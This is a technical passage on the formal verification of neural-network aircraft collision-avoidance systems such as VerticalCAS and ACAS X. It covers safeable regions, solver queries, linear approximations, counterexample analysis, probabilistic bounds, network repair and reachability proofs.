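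The lower line comes from a pilot who does the minimum each advisory requires. Starting at a climb rate of 20 ft/s, the ownship follows CL1500 for one second, SCL1500 for another and SCL2500 after that. It reaches 2,500 ft/min (41.67 ft/s) after about 3.6 seconds, so by τ = 6 this edge is already straight and needs no approximation.

The upper line comes from a pilot who climbs as hard as possible. Starting at 22 ft/s, the ownship accelerates upwards at g/2 for one second, and the system then reverses the advisory. The ownship is still accelerating downwards between 6 and 7 seconds, so this edge is a parabola, and the line is its tangent at τ = 6.5. The tangent adds at most 1.3 ft to the slice. The climb-rate band adds much more, placing the upper edge 12 to 14 ft too high for an ownship that is actually climbing at 20 ft/s.

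DES1500 is safeable everywhere in this slice, so the search covers all of it. A counterexample would be a state in which the network recommends a climb towards an intruder that it should have avoided by descending. Because of the ≥ sign, a tie for first place counts as a failure, which is cautious.

Slices with τ below 6 need one more change, because VerticalCAS always uses the τ = 6 advisory there. Julian and colleagues adjust the limits so that the solver evaluates the network at τ = 6. The actual time then affects only which altitudes are dangerous, so a slice from 4 to 4.5 seconds becomes a range of altitudes to check at τ = 6. Their main search used 42,032 queries of this general form across all nine networks.

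### Enlarging or shrinking the region

A region with straight edges can only approximate a curved one, so the engineer has to choose whether the approximation should be too large or too small. That choice determines which of the solver's answers is reliable.

| Linear region | If the solver finds no violation | If the solver finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the whole curved region | the property holds throughout the curved region | it may be a false alarm from the added strip |
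| Lies inside the curved region | a violation may exist in the omitted strip | it is genuine for the curved region |

A certifier needs the enlarged version because only that version supports a proof. Its false alarms create some extra work, but an analyst can quickly identify them by putting the counterexample into the exact formula. The shrunken version would suit an engineer who only wants examples for retraining. It never adds a false alarm, but it can miss dangerous states without any warning.

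Julian and colleagues say that they enlarge the unsafeable regions, but not whether they do so before or after computing the removed area, which is the area common to all of those regions. If they enlarge the regions first, the removed area is too large, and the search skips some states in which one advisory would still have worked. For two level aircraft, the 2 ft/s bands alone would make the removed area begin about a tenth of a second too early. This error is small, but it would leave a gap in a proof. An engineer can avoid it by computing the removed area separately, with every approximation reversed.

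### The test of 143,048 queries

Julian and colleagues tested whether the straight segments affected their results. They checked every advisory that may follow COC, using segments of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. For each length, they ran one version that enlarged the unsafeable region and one that shrank it. They kept the slices the same size so that the number of regions would not change. The test took 143,048 queries. If that is the total for all ten settings, each setting took about 14,300.

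Every setting gave 1,476 counterexamples. Julian and colleagues think this is most likely because counterexamples usually occur around the straight parts of the boundaries, where shorter segments make no difference. For instance, the lower edge in the query above is exactly straight for every segment length, so a network that wrongly advised a climb near it would fail in all ten settings.

A shrunken slice lies inside the enlarged one, so any violation in the shrunken slice is also in the enlarged slice. If the slices match one to one, equal counts mean that the same slices failed both times and that none of the failures was a false alarm caused by replacing a curve with straight lines.

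The error bound makes this result less surprising. Changing from chords to tangents moves an edge by at most about 4 ft at g/4 and 5.4 ft at g/3. Each failing slice adds one to the count, whether the network is wrong throughout the slice or only in one corner, so the total could change only if some slice had violations in that narrow strip and nowhere else.

The test also leaves the larger approximation unexamined, since Julian and colleagues don't mention varying the climb-rate bands. If they didn't, the bands enlarged the region in all ten settings, including those meant to shrink it. A counterexample from a "shrunken" slice could therefore still be a false alarm. In the example query, this could happen if the ownship were climbing at 20 ft/s and the intruder were within 12 ft of the upper edge. An analyst could rule this out by recomputing the boundary for the climb rate in the counterexample.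 A second test with narrower bands would show how often the bands cause false alarms.

### Linear bounds on the motion itself

A different approach is to approximate the equations of motion and use the solver to find which states are dangerous. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) does this for systems that move in fixed time steps under the control of a neural network. It puts piecewise-linear bounds above and below every curved part of the formula for the next state.

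OVERT first breaks a complicated formula into simple steps by introducing extra variables. For example, $\sin(x^2 + y)$ becomes $u = x^2$, $w = u + y$ and $z = \sin w$. Only the square and the sine are curved, and each depends on a single variable. OVERT converts products into sums of logarithms so that their curved steps also depend on one variable each. It then divides each curve into parts that each bend in only one direction. Where the curve bends upwards, chords give the upper bound and tangents the lower one, and where it bends downwards the reverse is true.

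Sidrane and colleagues also derive where to place the joints between segments to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For chords, the slope of the curve at each joint should equal the slope of the line between the two neighbouring joints. On a parabola, this condition gives equal spacing, so the evenly spaced segments that Julian and colleagues used are the best choice for chords by this measure. OVERT also moves each bound outwards by a small margin so that rounding errors can't push it across the curve.

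After this step, the motion and the network both consist of linear pieces, so one solver can handle them together. Sidrane and colleagues first tried Reluplex but found a mixed-integer program faster. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable, either 0 or 1, that records whether it is on or off. To cover several time steps, OVERT repeats the equations for each step and connects them.

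Long runs are difficult because every step adds another copy of the network. OVERT can simplify the problem by replacing all the states reachable so far with a box around them and starting again from there. But the box includes states that the system can't reach, and this error grows with each step. For one pendulum controller, restarting at every step took less than 4 minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove the property. Keeping the full equations for up to ten steps at a time proved it in just under 12 minutes.

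On a smaller pendulum network, OVERT proved the property in 99 seconds when it computed reachable sets and in 77 seconds when it looked for a violation directly. NNV, another tool for computing reachable sets, took 483 seconds and failed because its sets were too loose. The general nonlinear solver dReal had not returned a result after 12 hours. The other test systems were a rotating actuator, a car and an adaptive cruise control, so these results don't show how well the method would work on aircraft.

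The motion in VerticalCAS may need little or no approximation. If the system works in one-second steps and vertical acceleration is constant during each step, the next altitude is a linear function of the current altitude and vertical rate. The safe-region formulas contain squared terms because they cover any length of time at once. Turning flight is harder to express linearly because it involves sines and cosines.

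The size of the problem would be a greater obstacle. An encounter that starts at τ = 40 involves 40 decisions, and 40 copies of a VerticalCAS network contain 10,800 ReLUs. Each advisory also determines which of the nine networks runs next. With a safeable region, the solver has to check only one decision.

A newer version of OVERT reduces some of the computation. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) bound functions of several variables with flat-faced shapes and use the problem's structure to keep the mixed-integer programs small. They report better results than both the original OVERT tool and CORA, a leading tool that tracks whole sets of states through the system step by step. Like OVERT, their method covers a fixed number of time steps.

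### Keeping the curved region exact

Teuber and colleagues keep the exact formula for the safe region and use linear approximations only to narrow the search. They also tried giving the formula and the network directly to six general-purpose solvers that accept polynomials. On a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, three of the solvers timed out after 12 hours, one ran out of memory and two stopped without an answer, while the team's own tool took about a minute and a half.

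Their method, Mosaic, works in four stages:

1. It divides the network's input space into tiles that don't overlap. The formula for a VerticalCAS network contains up to 112 separate conditions, and in the worst case, expanding all the combinations would give up to 39 trillion cases. Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries for that network.
2. It uses OVERT to add linear bounds around each curved condition. These bounds apply to the whole formula, so Mosaic doesn't search the gap between a curve and its bound twice in neighbouring tiles.
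3. It passes the linear conditions for each tile to a network verifier called nnenum, which lists every area in which the network violates them.
4. It checks each of those areas against the exact curved formula, and discards the area if it contains no real violation.

The last stage is practical because around any counterexample, every ReLU stays on the same linear piece, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Mosaic can replace 270 ReLUs with that formula, which leaves the exact solver with only the network's few inputs to handle. This makes the method complete as well as sound. If the curved region contains a violation, Mosaic finds it, and it reports no false alarms.

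The table gives the details behind the two passes and six failures mentioned earlier for VerticalCAS advisories followed to the end.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Areas containing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | safe | 0.35 | none |
| DND | safe | 0.28 | none |
| DES1500 | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| CL1500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| SDES1500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
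| SCL1500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| SDES2500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| SCL2500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

For each unsafe network, the first counterexample appeared within an hour and a half, and most of the remaining time was spent finding the rest. The networks can't be ranked by danger from their number of areas, because some areas are tiny and others large. The complete list is still useful for retraining, or for deciding where a backup controller should take over. By contrast, the search by Julian and colleagues returns at most one point for each slice. In one of the new counterexamples, the pilot has been following CL1500 when the network reverses the advisory to SDES1500, and an NMAC occurs six seconds later.

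The tool needed the exact check to prove the DNC network safe, because with linear bounds alone it reported violations that did not exist. Teuber and colleagues' conclusion that the method of Julian and colleagues is insufficient to prove safety seems too strong, since that method might also have proved the DNC network safe. Teuber and colleagues mainly used OVERT's coarsest setting, and their bounds had to cover the full range of climb rates at once. For comparison, a single chord across climb rates from 0 to 100 ft/s would misstate the term $v^2/(2a_{lo})$ by up to 155 ft. Julian and colleagues used narrow bands and short segments, and their own test found no false alarms from the segments.

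The exact check does not require engineers to choose the widths of the bands and segments in advance. With a purely linear method, an engineer who gets a false alarm has to refine the approximation and try again, without knowing how much refinement will be enough. If a network's switching boundary touches the edge of the safe region, there may be no finite refinement that is enough.

Teuber and colleagues have not applied the method to safeable regions, but it should work on them, because their edges are also parabolas and straight lines. An exact check would still find the counterexamples at the points where the climb and descend regions meet, because they come from the property itself, not the linear approximation.

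## What the search found and what a counterexample shows

In their main search, Julian and colleagues used Reluplex to run 42,032 queries on the nine VerticalCAS networks, which took 11 hours on nine parallel threads. Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples, which are states where a network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. They report this as 9.14% of all queries, but their counts give 9.41%, so they probably swapped two digits.

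None of the nine networks passed. The totals per network range from 361, where the previous advisory is CL1500, to 555, where it is "do not climb". These are the counts for each advisory that the networks wrongly gave, summed across all nine.

| Advisory given | Counterexamples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 2,605 | 65.8% |
| SDES1500 | 325 | 8.2% |
| DES1500 | 222 | 5.6% |
| SDES2500 | 212 | 5.4% |
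| SCL2500 | 199 | 5.0% |
| SCL1500 | 185 | 4.7% |
| CL1500 | 118 | 3.0% |
| DNC | 58 | 1.5% |
| DND | 33 | 0.8% |

The most common fault is failing to alert, where a network gives COC ("clear of conflict") when it should give an alert. Some imbalance is unsurprising because all nine networks can give COC, while only four can give the 2,500 ft/min advisories. That doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since all nine can also give "do not climb" and "do not descend", which together account for only 91 counterexamples.

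Apart from COC, the two largest entries are reversals. There are 133 cases of DES1500 straight after "do not descend", and 117 of SDES1500 straight after CL1500, the same reversal that produced an NMAC in the example from Teuber and colleagues. The mirror image of the first case, CL1500 after "do not climb", has only 47 cases. The regions for climbing and descending are mirror images, so the difference presumably comes from the networks or from the table they learned.

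Julian and colleagues also plotted the counterexamples for the network whose previous advisory is COC, and found them most often around τ = 7 seconds. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that a later advisory can correct almost any mistake when τ is much larger, and the search excludes states where τ is much smaller because every advisory there is unsafeable.

The rough vertical stripes in the plot come from the solver, not the network. Reluplex tends to return points on the edge of a slice because it moves an out-of-bounds variable only as far as the bound. In the earlier query about |x|, for instance, it stopped at an output of exactly 0.5, although any value up to 1 would have satisfied the query. The cluster helps show where the network needs work, but its exact position depends partly on the slice boundaries.

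### What one counterexample establishes

A satisfiable result means only that the slice contains at least one input for which the network scores the forbidden advisory at least as high as every other.

An aircraft may never reach the state in a counterexample. The search for each network covers ownship vertical rates from −100 to 100 ft/s, whatever the previous advisory was. Suppose the previous advisory was SCL2500. A compliant pilot has then spent at least one second accelerating upwards at g/3 or more, which adds at least 10.7 ft/s to the vertical rate. If the ownship never descends faster than 100 ft/s, its rate must now be above −90 ft/s, so five of the 100 climb-rate bands for this network contain only states that no compliant pilot can reach. A counterexample in those bands would not contradict the safety argument, which assumes compliance, but checking them is still useful because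 a pilot who ignored the advisory could reach them.

A counterexample also doesn't mean that an NMAC must follow. Suppose that in the example query from the previous section, the ownship is climbing at 20 ft/s, τ is 6 seconds, and a level intruder is 150 ft above. CL1500 is unsafeable in this state. Yet if the pilot does only the minimum for one second and the system then reverses the advisory, the ownship passes 135 ft below the intruder. If the pilot climbs at g/2 during that second, the ownship passes only 76 ft below. The counterexample shows that the system can no longer guarantee a safe outcome, and the actual outcome depends on the pilot and the next advisory.

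The fault may also lie in the score table. The table maximises an average over many possible futures, while the safeable region has to cover the worst response the model allows. If an encounter becomes dangerous only when the pilot responds in an unlikely way, COC may well have the best score in the table, and a network that copied the table perfectly would still fail the check. To tell whether the table is at fault, an engineer has to look up the state in it. In the Reluplex study, the network that violated property 8 had differed from its table. Julian and colleagues don't give the table's advisory for each of their counterexamples, and they suggest using the results to refine both the policy and the network.

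A counterexample is a single point, so it doesn't show how large or how likely the bad area around it is. The total number of counterexamples doesn't show this either, because it depends on how the regions are sliced. In the main search, the network for "previous advisory COC" had 456 counterexamples. The test of segment lengths found 1,476 for the same previous advisory, most likely because it used more and smaller slices. The 9.4% figure is therefore a share of queries, not the share of states in which the networks fail, let alone the share of encounters.

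### Sorting out the false alarms

A *spurious* counterexample normally means one that satisfies the query but not the property the query stands for. Julian and colleagues also use the word for points that do violate the property but pose little threat. The difference matters in practice, because better approximations can remove only the first kind. An engineer could sort a list of counterexamples with these checks:

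1. Run the network on the point, using the arithmetic of the aircraft's computer. If the forbidden advisory no longer wins, rounding in the solver produced the result.
2. Put the exact climb rate into the exact curved formula. If the advisory turns out to be safeable, the point lies in the strip that the bands and straight segments added.
3. Repeat the calculation for realistic closing speeds. If the advisory is safeable at all of them, the violation depends on the infinitely wide puck.
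4. Look for a safeable advisory that the transition rules permit. If there is none, retraining has no better answer to aim for.
5. Look up the table's advisory. If it matches the network's, the table needs changing first.

Mosaic, the method from Teuber and colleagues, performs the second check automatically. The third and fourth checks need a person to decide which encounters count as realistic and which rules apply.

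### What an unsatisfiable result establishes

An unsatisfiable result applies to every input in its slice, including everything in the curved region that the slice encloses. Julian and colleagues mention no queries that timed out, so the network presumably never gives the advisory being checked in the other 38,075 slices.

The transition rules allow 65 combinations of a previous advisory and a new one, and the property is proved for the 23 that have no counterexamples. After COC, for example, the network never gives "do not descend" in a state where that is unsafeable and another advisory is safeable. Some of these proofs may not mean much, because a network that almost never gives an advisory has few chances to give it wrongly. The safety argument for a whole encounter also needs every combination to pass, because a single unsafeable advisory breaks the induction.

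The result is also only as reliable as the solver. To address this, some tools now write a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to shorten the proofs produced by a version of Marabou that does this, and tests them on six sets of problems, including the ACAS Xu networks. This version of Marabou does not yet scale to every benchmark in the verification competition. But the ACAS Xu networks are slightly larger than the VerticalCAS ones, so a certifier could reasonably ask for checkable proofs for VerticalCAS.

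A checked proof wouldn't reveal a mistake in the query. If an engineer made the removed area too large, the solver would correctly report that it found no counterexample in the remaining states.

### A real fault and an unavoidable one

Julian and colleagues show two counterexamples in detail, and an engineer would have to treat them very differently.

In the first counterexample, the network gives COC when the intruder is at a similar altitude and little time remains. A plot of the network's advisories around that point shows a large area of COC overlapping the region where COC is unsafeable, so the error is larger than a slightly misplaced boundary. Julian and colleagues conclude that the policy and the network need to discourage COC in these situations.

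Such a mistake can leave a pilot too little time to avoid an NMAC. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, τ is 5 seconds and the previous advisory was COC. If the system gives CL1500 now and strengthens it as fast as the rules allow, a pilot who does the minimum required gains 118 ft and avoids an NMAC. If the system gives COC for one more second and the pilot stays level, the same sequence of climbs gains only 76 ft, which is not enough. An engineer can usually correct this fault by making the network alert earlier, but it will then alert more often.

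The second counterexample is a DES1500 advisory next to the point where the climb and descend regions meet, so retraining is unlikely to help.

Julian and colleagues say that many counterexamples lie on boundaries between advisories, but they don't say how many. The table gives a rough upper limit for errors at the boundary between climbing and descending, since advisories other than COC account for 1,352 counterexamples, about a third of the total. Not all of those will be near that boundary, so the strictness of the property probably can't explain most of the failures.

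### The same comparison with the actual ACAS X table

In 2015, before anyone checked the networks, Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the score table of ACAS X run 13. They covered all 648,591,384,375 stored states but left out a recently added advisory for encounters with several intruders. At each state, they tested the table's advisory against the explicit formula for the safe region. They counted a failure as a counterexample only if another advisory would have passed.

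Jeannin and colleagues found counterexamples at 2.3% of the states with a three-second pilot delay and 2.4% with no delay, about 15 billion states in each case. The other 97.7% includes states for which no advisory passed, so not all of it can be called safe. The 8% mentioned earlier comes from their later comparison, which counted only the states with COC as the previous advisory.

Some of the examples are much more worrying than others. In one, the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min, and the aircraft are closing at only 20 ft/s. The table gives COC. In the worst case the model allows, the pilot climbs for a second before the system can advise a descent. An NMAC occurs about 32 seconds after the start, with a vertical separation of 99.84 ft, about two inches inside the puck.

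In another counterexample, the aircraft would pass 11 ft apart vertically, but the starting state is not very plausible. The ownship is climbing at 10,000 ft/min, twice the maximum that Jeannin and colleagues give for a typical encounter, and the aircraft are closing at 2,350 ft/s.

The number of counterexamples can also fall when encounters become harder, because a state counts against the table only if a better advisory exists. A slower pilot can leave a state with no safeable advisory, which removes it from the count. In their later comparison, which used safeable regions, Jeannin and colleagues varied the pilot's delay and acceleration. With almost no free acceleration during the delay, lengthening the delay from zero to five seconds before the first response and from one to seven seconds before the second cut the counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million. The same change increased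 the number of states with no safeable advisory by about 600 million.

One counterexample, in which "do not climb" put the aircraft on a collision course, led the developers of ACAS X to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and they began improving it. Jeannin and colleagues also turned counterexamples into short test encounters, chosen to stress the full system. In many of these, ACAS X resolved the conflict with a later advisory.

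They discussed three ways to build the regions into the system itself. The designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when they compute the table, check each advisory in flight and replace any that fails, or add the penalty to the corrections that ACAS X already applies in flight. Checking each advisory offers the strongest guarantee if the model's assumptions hold, but it requires an extra component. For either penalty, someone has to choose the size.

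The comparison was a very thorough test but not a proof about the table, because ACAS X interpolates between stored states, and an advisory can score highest inside a cell without scoring highest at any corner. Suppose CL1500 scores 10 at one stored state and 0 at the next, DES1500 scores 0 and 10, and COC scores 9 at both. CL1500 scores highest at the first state and DES1500 at the second, but halfway between them both score 5 and COC scores highest with 9. A check of only the stored states would miss that COC advisory. The solver's queries cover the points in between, so in this respect the VerticalCAS networks were checked more completely than the real table. However, the table check included the pilot's delay, which the network queries left out.

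### Bounding the probability of a violation

A certifier who learns that a network has 3,957 counterexamples will want to know how much they matter. Probabilistic verification is meant to assess this by combining the solver's guarantees with a description of how likely different inputs or motions are.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a network is to satisfy a given property, assuming that its inputs follow a normal distribution. They divide the input space into boxes and use a verifier to show that the property holds everywhere in a box or fails everywhere in it. If boxes with a total probability of 90% are proved safe and boxes with 3% are proved unsafe, the probability that the network satisfies the property is between 90% and 97%. The method then splits the most probable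 undecided box, using sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to place the cuts so that large areas that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe stay whole.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, this method produced probability ranges between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide, taking less than seven minutes for each network. A simpler method that always halves a box along its longest side had not finished on any of the networks after two hours. For one network, the probability of satisfying the property was between 92.3% and 97.2%, so the probability of a violation was at least 2.8%.

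That range is not a probability of collision. Li and colleagues describe property 2 as forbidding COC from ranking first, but in the original list it forbids COC from ranking last. The property concerns a distant and much slower intruder, for which COC may be good advice, so a violation of their version may not be dangerous. The range also depends entirely on the assumed distribution. A distribution describing sensor noise around one state gives a very different result from one describing the traffic an aircraft meets in a year.

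Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, come closer to the question a certifier would ask. They divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to list every advisory $\mathcal{A}_c$ that the network might give somewhere in cell $c$. A model of random aircraft motion supplies the probability $T$ of moving from one cell to another. The probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is then at most

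$$P(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, P(c'),$$

with $P = 1$ for any cell that overlaps the unsafe states. If a cell contains both COC and CL1500, and the bounds for them are 2% and 0.1%, the whole cell gets 2%, even if the network gives COC in only a tiny corner. The model also assumes that each random outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach.

Both choices keep the bound valid but make it too high, so the method splits cells that contain more than one advisory until they reach a minimum size. This approach can distinguish a serious fault from one that requires an unlikely series of events, but its guarantee depends on the probabilities in the motion model, which are harder to justify than a limit on acceleration.

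### Using counterexamples to repair a network

Developers can add a counterexample to the training data, with a safeable advisory as the correct answer, then retrain the network and verify it again. This may not remove the failure, because the solver returns one point from each failing slice, usually on its edge, and a network can learn that point and still fail right beside it. If the table gives the same bad advisory, the corrected point also contradicts all the training data around it.

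*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) includes tests on the ACAS Xu networks. For four of them, the repaired network agreed with the original on between 99.1% and 99.8% of a large grid of inputs. That suggests repair needn't damage the rest of a network's behaviour, but the grid doesn't test the points in between, and COC is the output for so much of the input space that a change of 1% could matter. The property repaired in those four cases was property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues had already judged acceptable, and making a network satisfy a property improves safety only if the property matters for safety.

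If the fault is in the table, an engineer can change the penalties instead. Julian and Kochenderfer show that lowering the penalty for an alert, or adding penalties to the scores in flight, can make a controller provably safe under their model of aircraft motion. In the invented example from the first section, a climb advisory scored −0.011 and no advisory scored −0.008, so the system gave no alert. Halving the penalty for an alert raises the first score to −0.006, and the system alerts. It will also alert in many encounters that would have ended harmlessly, and too many nuisance alerts were one reason for replacing TCAS.

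*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes two general problems with repair. Retraining changes the whole controller, so it can introduce failures where it was previously safe, and fine-tuning does not guarantee that the cycle of training and checking will ever end. Correcting only the last action before a failure may also be too late. A car about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop in time, so the action that needs changing happened several steps earlier.

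Safeable regions help with the second problem, because they mark a state as bad while a correction is still possible. Repairing each safeable violation therefore corrects the network's advice at the right moment, provided that the regions are correct. The regions don't help with the first problem, so every repaired VerticalCAS network would need the full set of queries again.

ReachECO, a repair method proposed by Kresse and colleagues, works backwards from the failure. If no alternative action at one step leads to safety, it tries the step before, and continues until it finds an action that does or runs out of steps. It then changes the controller's action only in the small areas of the state space that need it. Two failures may require different actions in the same area, so the method has to find one set of changes that fixes them all. Kresse and colleagues prove that the process ends and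 that any controller it certifies is safe within the model, but it may end without a repair. Their controllers divide the inputs into boxes and give one fixed action in each, which makes exact local changes possible. But changing one weight in a VerticalCAS network can affect its scores across much of the input space. The tests covered cruise control, spacecraft-style docking and a car, so nobody yet knows how well this kind of repair would work for aircraft advisories.

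## Proving that whole encounters stay safe

Safeable regions let a solver check one decision at a time, but someone first has to derive the regions and prove that decisions which pass the check keep the whole encounter safe. *Reachability analysis* instead follows the encounters themselves. It starts with every state in which an encounter can begin, works out every state that could come next, and repeats. If no NMAC appears among these states, no encounter in the model leads to one. The alternating controller described earlier, which satisfies all ten ACAS Xu properties and still flies into the puck, would fail this test.

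### Following encounters forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer did this for the later VerticalCAS networks, which are smaller than those in the safeable study and built on the assumption that the intruder flies level. They divided the inputs into 653,600 boxes called *cells*, using 380 bands of relative altitude within 3,000 ft of the ownship, 43 bands of ownship vertical rate up to 2,500 ft/min in either direction, and 40 one-second steps of τ. The cells are smallest where the aircraft are close together in altitude.

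The analysis then goes as follows:

1. A verifier called Reluval, which bounds outputs and splits boxes much as α,β-CROWN does, lists every advisory that each network can give somewhere in each cell.
2. All cells with the largest τ count as reachable, since the encounter can begin in any of them.
3. For each reachable cell and each advisory listed for it, limits on the ownship's acceleration give a region that contains every possible state one second later. Every cell that this region touches becomes reachable.
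4. The cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range also become reachable at every step, because an intruder could arrive from above or below with less than 40 seconds left.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until an NMAC is reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

The steps have to continue after τ reaches zero because the intruder may be flying alongside at the same speed. Once the set does not change from one step to the next, it will never change again, so the guarantee has no time limit. A set could in principle keep changing, but Julian and Kochenderfer's sets always stopped changing. The first stage took about 52 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor time.

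### One step in numbers

Let $h$ be the intruder's relative altitude, $v$ the ownship's vertical rate and $a$ its acceleration. After one second, the new values $h'$ and $v'$ satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\min} - v_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max} \;\le\; &h' \;\le\; h_{\max} - v_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\min},\\
v_{\min} + a_{\min} \;\le\; &v' \;\le\; v_{\max} + a_{\max},\\
2h_{\min} - v_{\max} \;\le\; 2&h' + v' \;\le\; 2h_{\max} - v_{\min}.
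\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose that in one cell the intruder is 100 to 110 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. The network gives DES1500, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 11.2 to 13.2 ft/s². One second later, the intruder is 103.6 to 116.6 ft above the ownship, which is descending at 9.2 to 13.2 ft/s.

The third line of the formula removes combinations that can't occur. A pilot who ends up descending at 13.2 ft/s has accelerated as hard as the limits allow, which also increases the separation, so this descent rate can't occur with a separation of only 103.6 ft.

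If the neighbouring cells are the same size, the region touches six of them, covering altitudes from 100 to 120 ft and descent rates from 8 to 14 ft/s. The analysis treats every point in all six as reachable. The next step therefore includes an intruder only 100 ft above, although the real separation has grown to at least 103.6 ft. If the network also gives CL1500 in one corner of the original cell, the analysis assumes it could give CL1500 anywhere in that cell.

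### What the vertical proof allows the pilot to do

Julian and Kochenderfer gave each advisory a nominal acceleration, then widened the acceleration limits by δ in both directions, increasing δ until the proof failed. The ownship keeps its vertical rate once it complies with an advisory.

| δ (ft/s²) | Acceleration under COC (ft/s²) | Acceleration under CL1500 (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at τ = 0 (ft) | NMAC ruled out |
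|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | 12.2 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | −5 to 5 | 10.2 to 14.2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 8.2 to 16.2 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | −8 to 8 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | −9 to 9 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 | no |

With δ at zero, the reachable set settled 29 seconds after τ reached zero, with at least 530 ft of vertical separation.

The result at δ = 5 has a margin of only 1 ft, and the analysis checks separation only once a second. Between checks, an ownship accelerating at 17 ft/s² could come about 2 ft closer than at either check, so the result at δ = 4 is safer to rely on.

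Even at δ = 5, the proof covers a smaller range of accelerations than the model used to compute the table. Under COC, that model allows accelerations of up to 10.7 ft/s² (g/3) in either direction. A δ of 4 covers the model's full range for the other advisories, but COC would need a δ of 7.7, and the proof fails before δ gets that high. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a pilot who manoeuvres at more than about g/4 while the system is giving COC.

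Julian and Kochenderfer expected this gap, because the table weighs outcomes by their probability, while the proof counts any possible NMAC as a failure.

The analysis also covered a pilot who may be up to three seconds late. At each step, the ownship could follow any of the last three advisories, so the analysis had to record which advisories had led to each cell. With nine possible advisories, that means up to 729 sequences of three.

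Many NMACs then became reachable, even with δ at zero. If the intruder is just above the ownship, the system advises a descent. But the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb, which takes the ownship above the intruder, so the system advises a climb. By then the pilot may have begun the descent. The system keeps reversing its advice while the pilot follows out-of-date advisories, so the two aircraft stay close together.

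Julian and Kochenderfer removed these NMACs with a rule that allows only one reversal per encounter. If the network's output would cause a second reversal, the system keeps its previous advisory. The proof covers the networks and the rule together, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an aircraft that uses the networks without the rule.

### Turning flight

HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories, which makes the motion harder to bound. An aircraft flying at speed $v$ and turning at a constant rate $u$, in radians per second, moves forward by $v(1 - e_1(u))$ and sideways by $v\,e_2(u)$ in one second, where

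$$e_1(u) = \frac{u - \sin u}{u}, \qquad e_2(u) = \frac{1 - \cos u}{u}.$$

Both terms are zero in straight flight and small in a gentle turn. An aircraft flying at 200 ft/s and turning at 3.5° per second loses about 0.1 ft of forward distance and moves about 6 ft sideways. Julian and Kochenderfer bound each term separately for both aircraft and add the extremes.

The ownship's change of heading has a much larger effect. The intruder's coordinates are relative to the ownship's nose, so a turn of 3.5° moves an intruder 10,000 ft ahead about 610 ft to one side. An uncertainty of 0.2° in that turn shifts the intruder's calculated position by 35 ft either way. The analysis rotates the bounds to the new heading and draws another box around the result, which adds more states that can't occur.

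Distance and bearing gave even looser bounds, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained the networks to take forward and sideways distances instead. They used 74.1 million cells, with a separate band for each degree of relative heading. The 14.8 billion Reluval queries took 227 hours of processor time.

The proof succeeded when both aircraft kept exactly to their nominal turn rates. The aircraft stayed at least 1,046 ft apart, and the reachable set settled 115 seconds after τ reached zero. The nominal rates are 1.5° per second for a weak turn and 3.5° per second for a strong one, with straight flight under COC and for the intruder. The table's model is much looser. It allows strong turns of 2° to 4° per second, turns of up to 1.5° per second under COC, and intruder turns of up to 1° per second.

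Relaxing the nominal turn rates slightly made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and trained new networks. The new system alerted more often and passed verification with every turn rate relaxed by 0.2° per second, which is only a fifth of the turn rate that the table's model allows the intruder.

Two other tests failed. The ownship is normally slightly faster than the intruder, and the proof no longer worked when their speeds were equal. Suppose the cells are 100 ft long and an intruder follows directly behind at the ownship's speed, so the real distance between them stays the same. If the bounds are too loose by even 1 ft, the calculated region spills into the next cell, and the analysis treats that whole cell as reachable. The same thing happens every second, so the intruder seems to gain 100 ft each time until it reaches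 the puck. If the ownship is 15 ft/s faster, an error of less than 15 ft doesn't cause this.

In the other test, Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, which is 500 ft at a distance of 10,000 ft. They enlarged each cell by that amount before listing its advisories, which made Reluval about a hundred times slower. Many of the enlarged cells contained both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory was, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. They suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or using the same kind of rule as in the vertical system.

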